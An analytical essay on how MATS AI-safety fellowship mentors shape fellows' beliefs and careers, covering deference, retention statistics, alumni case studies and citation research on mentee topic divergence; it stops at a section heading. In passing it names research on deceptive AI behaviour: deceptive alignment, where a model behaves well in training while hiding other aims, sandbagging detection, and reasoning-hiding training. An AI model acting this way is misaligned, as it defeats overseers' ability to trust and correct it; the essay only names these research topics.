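One alumnus told MATS in the 2024 survey that "rapidly internalizing the world-models" of experienced researchers had been the most valuable part of the program. The example the alumnus gave was a working understanding of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. That is closer to a skill than to a belief about AI's dangers, so the comment doesn't clearly describe fellows adopting their mentors' beliefs. The alumnus also said that contact with experienced people other than the mentor had served the same purpose.

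Another alumnus valued getting a better picture of the field, but called this "an osmosis process" that was hard to attribute to particular people. Seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties had all contributed. If this is typical, fellows may take on the views of the community around them as much as their mentor's.

Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, was one of five participants in its first program. In an interview with the podcast host Jacob Haimes, Kidd recalled reading a great deal by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who was the program's mentor, and said it was "massively influencing me". Kidd then took charge of choosing mentors for the next program, so what a newcomer reads in a couple of months can affect many other people.

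There are also signs that some fellows move away from their mentors. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, mentions several who changed mentors during the program because their research interests had diverged. Itamar Pres, who took part in Neel Nanda's training phase in summer 2023, wrote almost a year later that it had made them more confident in their own intuitions and more sceptical. Another alumnus said that MATS had probably turned them towards technical research, but was less than 70% sure this was good.

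These accounts show that influence happens and that it isn't all in one direction. They don't show how fast it happens, because nobody in them describes both what they believed before the program and when they stopped believing it. People who changed their minds gradually may not remember their earlier views.

### How MATS tries to prevent deference

Kidd's 2023 post responds to the worry that fellows will defer to mentors and stop examining important assumptions. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", which means learning a mentor's model well enough to use it, but not taking it on trust. MATS also encouraged fellows to treat the project as their own and had them justify it in the research plan.

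Kidd also emphasizes the influence of peers, whom fellows see far more than they see their mentors. Fellows usually shared an office with others in their stream, so MATS tried to mix streams in its housing and course discussion groups. It also invited seminar speakers with opposing views.

Some of these measures have since weakened. MATS dropped the shared course and, because attendance had been low, cut guest seminars from 23 in summer 2023 to 12 the following winter. Housing and meals still bring fellows from different streams together, which may matter more than any organised discussion. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the measures reduces deference.

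### Whether it is good to absorb a mentor's views quickly

The main argument for taking on a mentor's framing is that judgement is very hard to learn any other way, because much of what experienced researchers know never reaches a paper. Kidd told Haimes that people who work in the field's shared offices hear a lot that nobody publishes, partly because some honest opinions would look bad in public. A newcomer who adopts one researcher's detailed model can also use it to make predictions and find out where it fails. Ideas borrowed from several researchers may never form a view precise enough to test.

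One commenter on Kidd's post thought that too little deference was the greater danger, because inexperienced people who don't learn from experts tend to learn from each other. The commenter added that if the field is making any progress, it must contain some people whom newcomers should defer to, at least initially. MATS replied that a field fills up with naive, overconfident opinions if nobody absorbs the experts' models, but gets stuck in its existing ways of thinking if everyone absorbs them and defers.

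The main argument against taking on a mentor's framing quickly is that newcomers can't yet tell whether it is any good. In the matching example earlier, Ben ends up in stream Z if Chloe applies and in stream X if she withdraws. If he quickly adopts his mentor's beliefs, his opinion about the greatest danger from AI will depend on whether a stranger withdrew her application, though in either stream he will feel that the arguments convinced him.

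A fellow who adopts a mistaken framing from a mentor may not discover the mistake by doing the research. An interpretability project can meet its research goals even if interpretability turns out to do little for safety. Mentors can also be excellent researchers without knowing which problems matter most to the field.

If many fellows make the same mistake, they can shift the direction of the whole field. In winter 2023-24, 52% of MATS fellows' final presentations were about interpretability. MATS had about 60 fellows when it estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. It recognised that backing too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally steer the field, and decided to reduce interpretability's share. One critic of the earlier balance thinks the field would now be meaningfully worse off if strong engineers had kept moving into interpretability because a few senior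 researchers recommended it, without being able to evaluate it themselves.

Both arguments seem largely right, but they apply to different things. Adopting the mentor's framing quickly makes most sense for skills and problem choice, because a fellow gets regular feedback on these and can drop a habit that doesn't work. It is riskier for beliefs about which dangers matter, because feedback on those may take years. So a fellow should probably trust the mentor's judgement about the project for the first month or two, even when it seems odd, but be slower to adopt the mentor's ranking of the dangers.

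Fellows would benefit from writing down their ranking of research directions, with reasons, before the program and rereading it halfway through and at the end. If the ranking has changed, they should be able to name the argument that changed it and say how someone in another stream would answer that argument.

### A study that would measure the speed

MATS could measure this with fairly little effort. It already asks applicants to rank AI risks, and the finalists who don't get a place, such as the 63 people on the Summer 2026 waiting list, are a natural comparison group.

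The first survey should take place after applications close but before anyone receives an offer. Application answers can't serve as the baseline, because people write them to get in. Whoever runs the study should promise that neither mentors nor MATS staff will see individual answers, and should ideally work outside MATS. Fellows and finalists would answer again in weeks 2, 6 and 12, and six and twelve months after the program.

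Mentors would answer the first survey too. Each fellow's answers could then be compared with their mentor's, and each finalist's answers with those of a mentor who had ranked them. Using the mentors' original answers throughout would avoid counting cases where the fellow changed the mentor's mind.

Suppose everyone ranks eight dangers. Eight dangers make 28 pairs, and the distance between two people is the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a distance of 0%, and unrelated ones average 50%. With invented numbers, the average distance from the mentor might look like this:

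| | Before offers | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Finalists without a place | 36% | 34% | 33% |

In this example, by week 6 the fellows have moved 10 points closer to their mentors and the finalists have moved 2, a difference of 8 points. By week 12 the figures are 13 and 3, so the program accounts for about 10 points. Four fifths of that effect came in the first half.

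The study should also measure how far fellows' views move towards those of the other mentors in the cohort. If they move just as far as towards their own mentor's, fellows are absorbing the community's views, and their own mentor has no special influence.

To measure problem choice, participants could also divide an imaginary budget among ten short research proposals. To measure vocabulary, they could write 200 words on how AI might go wrong, and readers who aren't told who wrote each piece could guess the writer's stream. A short practical test would track skills.

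Participants should also write the best case for the mentor's view and for its strongest rival, and researchers on each side could judge whether they recognise their own position in what was written. A fellow who agrees with the mentor has probably learned something if they can explain both sides, but may just be deferring if they can't explain the rival view.

A single cohort would be enough to detect only a fairly large effect. If changes in people's views have a standard deviation of 15 points, and all 120 fellows and 63 finalists reply, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points between the two groups. If only 46% reply, as in the 2024 alumni survey, the difference would have to be about 10 points for the same chance of detection. Both figures are slightly too low, because fellows who share a mentor will tend to change their views together. MATS runs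 three cohorts a year, so it could combine several to detect smaller effects.

A harder problem is that finalists differ from fellows in ways that could affect how their views change. Some finalists will also join another fellowship, perhaps with the same mentors, or get a place at MATS later from the waiting list. Random assignment would be better where it is possible. In the Anthropic stream, fellows meet their mentors before the matching is final, and two mentors must sometimes suit a fellow equally well. A coin toss could settle those cases, and researchers could then check whether the fellows' views moved more towards those of the mentor they got than towards those of the other.

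## Whether graduates stay in the mentor's line of work

When a fellowship ends, fellows need a job, a grant or a place on a PhD program. Whether they stay in their mentor's line of work may depend more on which of these they can get than on their research views. Most MATS alumni who have been traced still work on AI safety, but nobody seems to have counted how many still follow their mentor's research agenda.

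A graduate can stay in the field while leaving both the agenda and the mentor. Suppose the software engineer in London finishes David Lindner's stream on scheming and joins a government institute, where she tests whether models could help someone make a pathogen. She would still work on AI safety, but on a different problem and for a different employer than Lindner. She could also keep only his employer, by doing interpretability at Google DeepMind, or only his agenda, by studying scheming at a small nonprofit. Programs mostly publish figures on whether graduates stay in the field, which are the easiest to collect but the least useful for judging a mentor's influence.

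### How many stay in the field

MATS has published several figures for the share of its alumni who work in the field:

| When MATS gave the figure | Whom it covers | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72 survey respondents from the first four programs | 78% |
| Autumn 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| Around January 2026 | "Alumni", with no cut-off date | About 80% |
| June 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
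| December 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% |

The last two figures cover different people, so they don't show that the share fell by five points in the second half of 2026. The 80% in Dhan (2026), *Apply by Jun. 7*, a call for applications from a MATS employee, leaves out everyone who graduated in 2025, while the 75% on MATS's website includes them. The 80% may also date from before June, since MATS had given the same figure for the same group the previous autumn.

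The extra people could easily account for the whole difference. MATS counted 446 fellows up to early 2026, and about 175 of them finished the main program in 2025 (77 in winter and 98 in summer). If about two thirds of those 175 and 80% of the other 271 work in the field, the overall share would be 75%. This is a rough calculation, because some people attended twice. But two thirds would not be surprising for people who have had so little time to find a job. Anyone who took a twelve-month extension after Summer 2025 had been looking for only a few months by December 2026. To show whether people leave the field, MATS would have to report on the same group at two dates.

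Neither figure comes with the number of alumni MATS managed to trace, and that number can make a large difference to how the percentage should be read. For *USEQIP* (2026), a review of an undergraduate summer school in quantum information, the organisers searched public profiles for 387 alumni and found information on 320. They report that 66% continued in quantum-related fields, leaving out the people they couldn't find and those who were still undergraduates. But the 77 people they count in quantum jobs and the 114 in relevant graduate study make up only 49% of all 387. Readers can't recalculate MATS's 75% in this way without similar counts.

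MATS's 2024 survey of about 157 alumni had a 46% response rate. Among those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The true share of alumni in the field was therefore between 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, and 90%, if none of them had. It was probably a little below the 78% found among respondents, since people whose careers are going well tend to be more willing to fill in a careers survey.

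"Doing alignment research independently" can also describe situations as different as a well-funded project and a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years, had found short-term grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that they would have much impact.

It isn't always clear who has left, either. Three alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, or making models more powerful. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The third was helping safety start-ups at an incubator, which most people would probably count as staying in the field.

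In a smaller follow-up about five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows who took it. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. MATS called their unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program.

The best outside evidence is one person's dataset of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI. Of those people, 72 (11.1%) took another fellowship afterwards. The figure was 6.9% (15 of 218) for MATS and 20.2% (17 of 84) for ERA. The author thought 11.1% was surprisingly high for programs meant to lead straight to a job.

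A second fellowship is a mixed sign, because the person is still in the field but hasn't found a permanent place in it. MATS's figure may be low partly because its extension gives fellows extra months they might otherwise seek in another program. Some people in the dataset were also still in their fellowships, so they had not had time to start another.

The same author estimated that the share of fellows who stay in AI safety is close to MATS's own figure, and that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The author made these estimates quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the results as a rough guide. That someone outside MATS got a similar answer is mildly reassuring, but both figures depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as safety work.

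### How many stay with the mentor

The extension is the most common way to stay with a mentor. Of the 98 fellows in Summer 2025, 75 continued into it. In spring 2024, 50 of the 63 fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, which was 72% of applicants but only 57% of the cohort. Funding probably explains some of the rise since then. In 2024, fellows had to secure their own grants for a four-month extension, while MATS now funds six to twelve months.

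Most fellows seem to use the extension to finish the research they started. Almost all of the 2024 group said they wanted to continue their research, and they generally felt they had only begun to build momentum during the main program. They also needed their mentor's endorsement, which gave them a reason not to change direction just before applying. So a fellow who is still on the mentor's topic nine months after arriving may just be finishing the paper.

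Fellows can also start to move away from their mentor's line of work during the extension. Mentors were less involved during the 2024 extension, and MATS expected fellows to be more independent. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension for the time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

Joining the mentor's employer is a longer commitment. Anthropic says over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of its program went on to work there full-time on AI safety. It earlier reported over 40% for an early cohort. The drop means very little, because 40% of a pilot as small as the one Anthropic planned is about half a dozen people.

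Even a 35% hiring rate is high, but the fellowship also gives Anthropic a long time to assess fellows as potential hires. Fellows who take a job there don't necessarily join their mentor's team or keep the same topic. Anthropic doesn't publish how many former fellows changed research area when it hired them.

No comparable figure exists for MATS, whose mentors work for dozens of employers. In its 2025 survey, 21 alumni credited a mentor's reference, so mentors still mattered after the program, but a good reference is just as useful for getting a job elsewhere. *MATS fellow selection* also notes that the survey attracted successful and engaged alumni, so the share of all alumni who would credit a reference is probably lower.

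Mentors and fellows can also keep working together without sharing an employer, and a count based on employers would miss these collaborations. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years.

### Six careers

The only evidence on whether graduates stay with their mentor's agenda is individual cases. MATS's alumni profiles list the mentor and later work of some graduates. MATS features the six below because they did well, so they show possible outcomes but not how common they are.

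| Fellow | Mentor | Later work | Kept the agenda? | Joined the mentor's organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cody Rushing | Buck Shlegeris | AI control at Redwood Research | Yes | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | Evan Hubinger, Summer 2022 | PhD at Berkeley, then alignment stress-testing at Anthropic | No, but neither did the mentor | Yes, two years later |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Evan Hubinger, Winter 2022-23 | Runs Apollo Research | Same danger, different methods | No |
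| Jesse Hoogland | Evan Hubinger, Winter 2022-23 | Runs Timaeus | No | No |
| Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda, Winter 2023-24 | Leads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute | Partly | No |
| Thomas Larsen | John Wentworth, Summer 2022, then Nate Soares, Winter 2022-23 | Research at MIRI, then policy advocacy, then forecasting | No | Yes, then left |

Only Rushing clearly stayed in every sense. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes Rushing as an undergraduate working with Shlegeris on AI control and lists Redwood Research as Rushing's organisation.

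Hobbhahn and Hoogland make the most useful comparison, because Hubinger mentored both in the same winter. Hubinger's stream was about deceptive AI, particularly deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is hiding other aims. Hobbhahn published several pieces on interpretability around that time, on subjects such as double descent (a model's errors falling, rising and then falling again as it grows), according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Hobbhahn then founded Apollo Research in London. MATS's *Apollo Research*, a description of the group's own stream, includes a question very close to Hubinger's subject, whether deceptive alignment becomes easier to discover as models become more capable. By 2026 Apollo was also building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents, according to London Tech Week's *Marius Hobbhahn*.

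Hobbhahn moved a long way from those early posts but kept working on the danger the stream was about. Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, and credits the other fellows. The founders could watch each other work and learn to trust each other before they committed to anything. A mentor's stream can therefore lead to an organisation on the mentor's theme with little involvement from the mentor.

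Hoogland became interested in how a network's internal structure develops during training. That interest led to conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, and then to a new agenda, developmental interpretability. Timaeus, the organisation Hoogland founded to pursue it, dates its planning to June 2023, only months after the winter program. Hubinger became one of its advisers, so Hoogland left the mentor's agenda on good terms. In the 2024 survey, the founders of Timaeus guessed that something like their agenda would have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

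Hoogland's interests have since moved partly back toward Hubinger's subject. MATS's mentor profile, *Jesse Hoogland*, lists scheming and deception among Hoogland's areas of focus. A count made in 2024 would probably have recorded Hoogland as having left Hubinger's subject, but one based on this profile might not. More recently, Hoogland announced a new organisation founded by researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

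Treutlein's case is odder, because Treutlein left the topic of an early paper with Hubinger, the mentor, but ended up doing much the same kind of work as Hubinger. In 2022, when Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, the two wrote a paper with others on how to safely use models that only make predictions. Treutlein published a follow-up on how to reward honest predictions and began a PhD. Since 2024 Treutlein has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which Hubinger had also joined. By then Hubinger's work had changed too. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger discusses two papers on model organisms.

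Bloom still works on interpretability at the UK AI Security Institute, but the job also covers loss of control and how well people can monitor models. Bloom's team has published work on detecting sandbagging. Larsen moved furthest from technical research. After two MATS programs, Larsen continued the work at MIRI, where Soares was, then left to found an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and is now at the AI Futures Project. Larsen credits MATS with "a much deeper view of the alignment problem" and with showing which parts of it mattered most. If that view led Larsen to policy, MATS had a large influence on Larsen's career even though Larsen left both mentors' agendas.

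### Counting from published papers

Researchers could use public papers to work out what share of graduates keep their mentor's agenda. MATS lists its fellows' papers with authors and dates, and keeps a tracker of alumni publications. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which uses the tracker, reports the number of papers and citations but not the papers' subjects, so someone would still have to read the abstracts.

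The count could go like this:

1. For each stream, write a one-paragraph description of the mentor's agenda from the papers the mentor published in the two years before the program.
2. Collect every paper that each fellow first posted between one and three years after leaving MATS, including the extension. Leave out late versions of the fellowship project.
3. Remove the names, and have two people judge separately whether each paper belongs to the agenda. A third person settles disagreements.
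4. Count a fellow as having kept the agenda if more than half of their papers belong to it.

Here is an invented stream of ten fellows, pooled over several cohorts:

| Fellow | Later papers | Papers in the mentor's agenda | Kept the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 0 | No |
| D | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| E | 6 | 1 | No |
| F | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| G | 4 | 0 | No |
| H, I and J | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

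Four of the seven fellows with later papers (57%) kept the agenda. Counting papers instead gives 11 out of 25 (44%), because E, a prolific author, has moved on. Counting people is a better way to judge a mentor's influence, since one busy author could otherwise decide the result. H, I and J, who have no later papers, may have left research or may work for companies that don't publish. The share among all ten is therefore between 40%, if none of the three kept the agenda, and 70%, if all did.

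A count based on papers would miss many people at MATS. The tracker's table covers 295 people from the four cohorts from Winter 2023-24 to Summer 2025, and 203 of them (69%) have at least one publication. The share is 75% for those who took the extension and 59% for those who didn't. The count would therefore overrepresent the people who stayed with their mentors longest, and would probably overstate how many continue their mentor's agenda.

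Suppose also that the mentor has changed subject since the program, and that all four of G's papers are on the new one. G then counts as having left if judged by the mentor's old agenda, but as having followed the mentor if judged by the new one. It would be best to report both results, because a fellow who still works on a topic the mentor has abandoned is in a very different position from one who moves whenever the mentor does.

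The 57% also needs a baseline, because in a popular area such as interpretability, many people would publish on the mentor's topic whoever had supervised them. Fellows in the other streams of the same cohorts are a natural comparison. If 20% of them also publish mostly within this mentor's agenda, being in the stream can account for at most 37 of the 57 percentage points.

Seven people are far too few for a reliable estimate. With four out of seven, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. If all 203 published fellows had later papers to classify, the margin of error would shrink to about seven percentage points either way, but many will have only a fellowship paper, so the real margin would be wider.

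It can be hard to tell who a fellow's mentor was. Nina Panickssery was in Hubinger's stream in summer 2023, wrote a well-known paper on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activity), and later joined Anthropic. MATS lists Hubinger as the mentor, but Turner and Cloud, who run the shard theory stream, include the paper among their stream's achievements, as part of a line of work on steering that began there. Steering might therefore count as a departure from Hubinger's agenda or equally as continuing the work of a second, unofficial mentor. Anyone counting how many graduates stayed should check each fellowship paper's author list and acknowledgements before assigning the fellow to a stream.

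### What staying would prove

Even if a count found that 60% of fellows keep their mentor's agenda, it would not show that mentors shape careers, because self-selection is as much of a problem here as it is with beliefs. The central score that MATS used for Summer 2026 adds to the problem, because it gave a considerable advantage to Empirical applicants who had already worked on their chosen streams' subjects. These applicants got full credit for research skills, while MATS multiplied the score by 0.85 for applicants with related experience and by 0.6 for those with distant experience. Comparing fellows' later papers with the ones they wrote before MATS would help separate old interests from new ones, though many newcomers have no earlier papers.

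The job market also affects who stays. Nearly all the extension fellows surveyed in 2024 wanted to join an existing safety organisation, and around 43% gave this as their first choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then joined one to work on safety. A third of those who answered the follow-up were researching independently. They could continue their mentor's agenda, but some would have dropped it for the right job offer. A fellow who loves interpretability may also take a job in evaluations because that is the job available.

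Employers have also tended to want people who can extend an existing agenda. In *The Cognitive Revolution*'s interview with Ryan Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the host describes three types of researcher that MATS has identified. "Connectors" define new agendas and often found organisations, "iterators" develop agendas through experiments, and "amplifiers" help research teams grow. Iterators have historically been in the highest demand, although this is starting to change as organisations grow and AI agents take over more of the coding. After a year of learning to run one mentor's kind of experiment, a fellow is a decent iterator in that area but would be a beginner elsewhere. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that a lack of experience with a specific agenda was one of the career obstacles that shrank most during the program. Having that experience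 makes it easier to stay, even for a fellow who has doubts about the agenda.

Some fellows seem to stay because they want to. According to one informal observation, MATS fellows liked the idea of working at a government AI institute or an evaluations organisation, but would rather continue their current research agenda. A critic replied that the cohort's interests came from how MATS had selected its mentors and fellows, though both claims could easily be true.

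Research agendas in this field change quickly, so "staying" is hard to define over more than a couple of years. Hubinger's agenda moved from theory to model organisms in about two years. The shard theory stream has produced papers on steering, on confining what a network learns to particular parts of it, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on training that hides a model's reasoning. Lee Sharkey was a co-author on MATS fellow Hoagy Cunningham's 2023 paper, which used sparse autoencoders to split a model's activity into features people can interpret. By 2026 Sharkey's stream was about parameter decomposition, so a fellow who had continued with sparse autoencoders would no longer have been working on the same method as Sharkey.

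Leaving is just as hard to interpret. A fellow might drop an agenda because the mentor taught them to judge research for themselves or put them off the subject, or because the work had reached a natural end. The careers of Hoogland and Larsen look like good outcomes for a mentored program, even though both would count as losses to their mentors' agendas in a retention figure. If all of a stream's fellows stay, the agenda might be excellent, or the mentor might not encourage them to question it.

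The coin toss suggested earlier for close calls in the Anthropic stream would also help test whether mentors influence what fellows work on later, if researchers followed the fellows' papers for three years. If fellows who won the toss for a mentor later published on that mentor's topics noticeably more often than those who lost, the mentor would be the likely cause.

Applicants can already do a rough version of this count for the streams they are considering. They should ask each mentor for the names of everyone who was in the stream two or three years ago, including those who struggled. Looking up ten people takes an evening. If most of them now work in the mentor's group, that is encouraging for an applicant who wants a job there. An applicant who is unsure about the agenda should look for people who moved to another area and are doing well in it, and ask them how the mentor reacted.

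## What other sciences show about moving away from a mentor's topics

Alignment fellowships are too new to show whether graduates who leave their mentor's subject do better in the long run than those who stay, but older sciences have decades of records on mentors and their trainees. In chemistry, neuroscience and physics, the most-cited scientists have tended to end up working on topics moderately different from their mentor's. In biomedical research, though, people trying to get established seem to have done better if they stayed fairly close to their mentor's topics. Both findings are correlations from careers very unlike a fellow's, but they are of some help in deciding what to do first after the program.

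### How to measure the distance

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, made the largest study of topic divergence, which is how far a former mentee's research topics are from the mentor's. They matched records of who trained whom from the Academic Family Tree, a website that volunteers fill in, to a database of publications. This gave them over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in the three fields, with nearly 10 million papers from 1960 to 2021. The pairs include only about 80,000 scientists, so many scientists must appear in several pairs.

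To find out what a pair worked on, Xing and colleagues put all the papers by either person into a network and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Papers on the same subject often get cited together, so they form clusters with many links inside and few to the rest. The researchers used a standard algorithm to find the clusters and treated each one with at least ten papers as a topic.

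A topic is new if the mentee published on it and the mentor did not. The ratio R is the share of the mentee's topics that are new, so it is 0 for a mentee who worked only on the mentor's topics and 1 for a mentee who worked on none of them. A mentor's topic is primary if it makes up a larger share of the mentor's papers than the mentor's median topic does, and secondary otherwise.

Here is an invented physicist with 100 papers, and a former student with 58:

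| Topic | Mentor's papers | Kind of topic | Mentee's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 45 | Primary | 12 |
| Atomic clocks | 30 | Primary | 0 |
| Quantum computing | 15 | Secondary | 15 |
| Light detectors | 10 | Secondary | 0 |
| Medical imaging | 0 | New | 20 |
| Gas sensors | 0 | New | 11 |

The mentor's median topic takes up 22.5% of the papers, which makes lasers and atomic clocks primary. The mentee shares two topics with the mentor and has started two new ones, so R is 2/4, or 1/2. R counts topics, not papers, so it would still be 1/2 if the mentee had written 200 papers on lasers.

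Xing and colleagues also used a finer measure, the average number of links on the shortest path between one of the mentor's papers and one of the mentee's. Two papers are one link apart if someone has cited them together, and two links apart if they have only each been cited alongside the same third paper.

A famous paper gets cited alongside many others, which shortens the paths to it, so citations affect both the measured distance and the success that distance is supposed to predict. To check whether this explained the main result, Xing and colleagues measured distance again using only the wording of titles and abstracts, and the result held.

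### Moderate distance goes with the most citations

In all three fields, mentees' citations rose with distance from the mentor up to a point and then fell. The pattern remained when Xing and colleagues allowed for the mentee's career length and number of papers and the mentor's own citations. They call it a paradox because some independence from the mentor seems to help, but too much seems to hurt. People couldn't easily recognise the peak in their own work, because a "moderate" distance is moderate only compared with the other pairs in the data.

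The most-cited 20% of mentees combined their mentor's topics with new ones more often than mentees in general, who more often kept entirely to their mentor's topics. Very few in either group worked only on new topics. The top group was more likely than the others to have an R above any given level up to about 0.7 or 0.8, but less likely to have an R above higher levels.

In their first ten years, mentees in general earned about as much credit for work on the mentor's primary topics as for work on secondary ones. Secondary topics brought clearly more credit than primary ones after ten to twenty years, and new topics overtook primary ones only after twenty. Mentees who were in the top 20% and also surpassed their mentor built their early reputations on the mentor's secondary topics, and their new topics overtook the primary ones sooner.

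Most mentees had less impact than their mentor in both primary and secondary topics (60% in chemistry, 61% in neuroscience and 56% in physics). About 37% of chemistry mentees had more impact than their mentor in secondary topics only. Between 2% and 5% of mentees did better in both, and about 1% did better in primary topics only.

Much of that 1% follows from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence against working on a mentor's main subject than it looks. A topic is primary because the mentor published a lot in it, and the comparison uses totals over whole careers, so the mentee starts far behind. A mentee could write the decade's best paper on lasers and still have fewer laser citations than a mentor with 45 papers on them. The early success in secondary topics is more informative, although those are by definition the topics where the mentor is easiest to beat.

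The number of papers someone writes may similarly affect the finding about new topics. A topic needs at least ten papers, so someone who writes 300 papers has more chances to start one than someone who writes 30, and will usually have more citations too. The regressions control for the number of papers, but the simple comparisons between the top group and everyone else do not.

Xing and colleagues also found that in chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who kept writing many papers with their mentor after their first five years had less impact in the long run. In physics, mentees who wrote many papers with their mentor during the first five years had less impact. In all three fields, mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact. Mentees whose mentors worked on a very large number of topics had somewhat less impact, perhaps because those mentors had less attention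 to give each person.

All these factors together explained about 20% of the variation in mentees' impact in chemistry and neuroscience, and 16% in physics. The factors include obvious influences, such as how many papers a person wrote, so distance from the mentor can account for only part of the explained variation. Someone who picks the ideal distance could still have an undistinguished career, and plenty of people did well at other distances.

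### Studies that point in different directions

An earlier study, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), found an advantage in independence but no limit to it. It followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Its main question was whether good mentoring matters, which is difficult to answer because good mentors attract good students. The study therefore compared mentors who later won a prize with others whose records before the prize matched theirs on 11 points, including citations, number of students and university rank. The future prizewinners' protégés were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves, after allowing for other factors.

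In the same regressions, protégés whose topics differed more from the mentor's were more likely to win prizes and to join the US National Academy of Sciences. Those who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor were less likely to do either. The size of this second effect is unclear because the paper's text and results table give different figures. In the text, going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds by 78%. In the table, the drop is about 2.8, which would cut them by 94%. For a more ordinary difference, such as 30% joint papers instead of 10%, the odds would be 26% or 43% lower, depending on which figure is right.

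Some of that may reflect a long career. People write most of their joint papers early, so anyone who publishes for another thirty years ends up with a small share of joint papers, whether or not independence helped them.

Ma and colleagues fitted a straight line for topic difference, so their model could not show a peak. Their result is compatible with the upside-down U if most protégés are still on the rising side of the curve. But the two studies don't independently confirm each other, since Yifang Ma worked on both and both use records from the Academic Family Tree.

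A study of people at an earlier stage is harder to reconcile with either. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covered 18,856 biomedical researchers, mostly neuroscientists, who had each trained under a graduate mentor and then a postdoctoral one. Trainees counted as having continued in academia if they later trained at least one person, and about 60% never did.

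Liénard and colleagues compared the wording of the abstracts that trainees and mentors had published by the end of the training, leaving out joint papers. Trainees who continued had written papers more similar to those of each mentor, and their two mentors tended to be less similar to each other. The researchers conclude that combining the knowledge of two different mentors helps, which requires staying reasonably close to both.

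In a model that included all the factors together, closeness to the postdoctoral mentor still helped, but closeness to the graduate mentor added nothing useful. The mentors' training records mattered more than any measure of similarity. For each extra person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, a trainee's odds of continuing were 8.9% higher. Trainees who had written more papers with the graduate mentor also went on to train more people, roughly the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found for joint papers and prizes.

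The studies seem to differ mainly because they measured different outcomes. Liénard and colleagues compared people who became established with people who didn't, while the other two studies were mostly about who became eminent. Staying close to a mentor's topics may help people get a job, and moving away may help those who already have one to stand out. That fits the results, though nobody seems to have tested it on a single group of people. Timing may also matter, if it is best to stay close during training and move away afterwards. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Liénard and colleagues found that similarity to the postdoctoral mentor in papers written after the training also predicted continuing.

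Even the advantage of having two different mentors is uncertain. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors did better than those with one. But when the supervisors' expertise differed more, students were more likely to train many people later and also more likely to train nobody. For a fellow considering a second fellowship in a very different stream, this suggests a riskier move with a larger possible benefit, whereas the biomedical results suggest a fairly safe improvement.

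### The pivot penalty

The "pivot penalty" is the tendency of work to have less impact the further it lies from its author's earlier work. Hill and colleagues documented this for established researchers in 2025, and Xing and colleagues think it is a likely reason citations fall at large distances from the mentor's topics. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the analysis neglected the benefits of pivoting and relied on journals where it could have used fields. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty.

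Changing direction early in a career seems to bring a fairly small disadvantage, as one might expect, since a newcomer has less expertise and reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programs at one large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. The researchers measured the distance between the two fields by comparing the vocabulary of published abstracts.

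Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, an average change of field was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, about the same as a 0.06 drop in undergraduate grade average. The overall admission rate was 15%. Field-changers who enrolled also graduated more slowly. Their rate of graduating at any given point was 10.7% lower than that of students who hadn't changed field. They published about as much as those students and were cited about as often, and there was no sign that they included more top performers.

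A reference from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty. This is less certain than the penalty itself, because the result was statistically significant under two of the three distance measures but not under the main one.

The moves in this study are mostly larger than those between alignment streams. The average change of field was about as large as going from physics to astronomy. Someone who goes from interpretability to evaluations stays within machine learning and would probably not count as having moved, although going from interpretability to AI law would be a large move.

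### How much applies to a three-month fellowship

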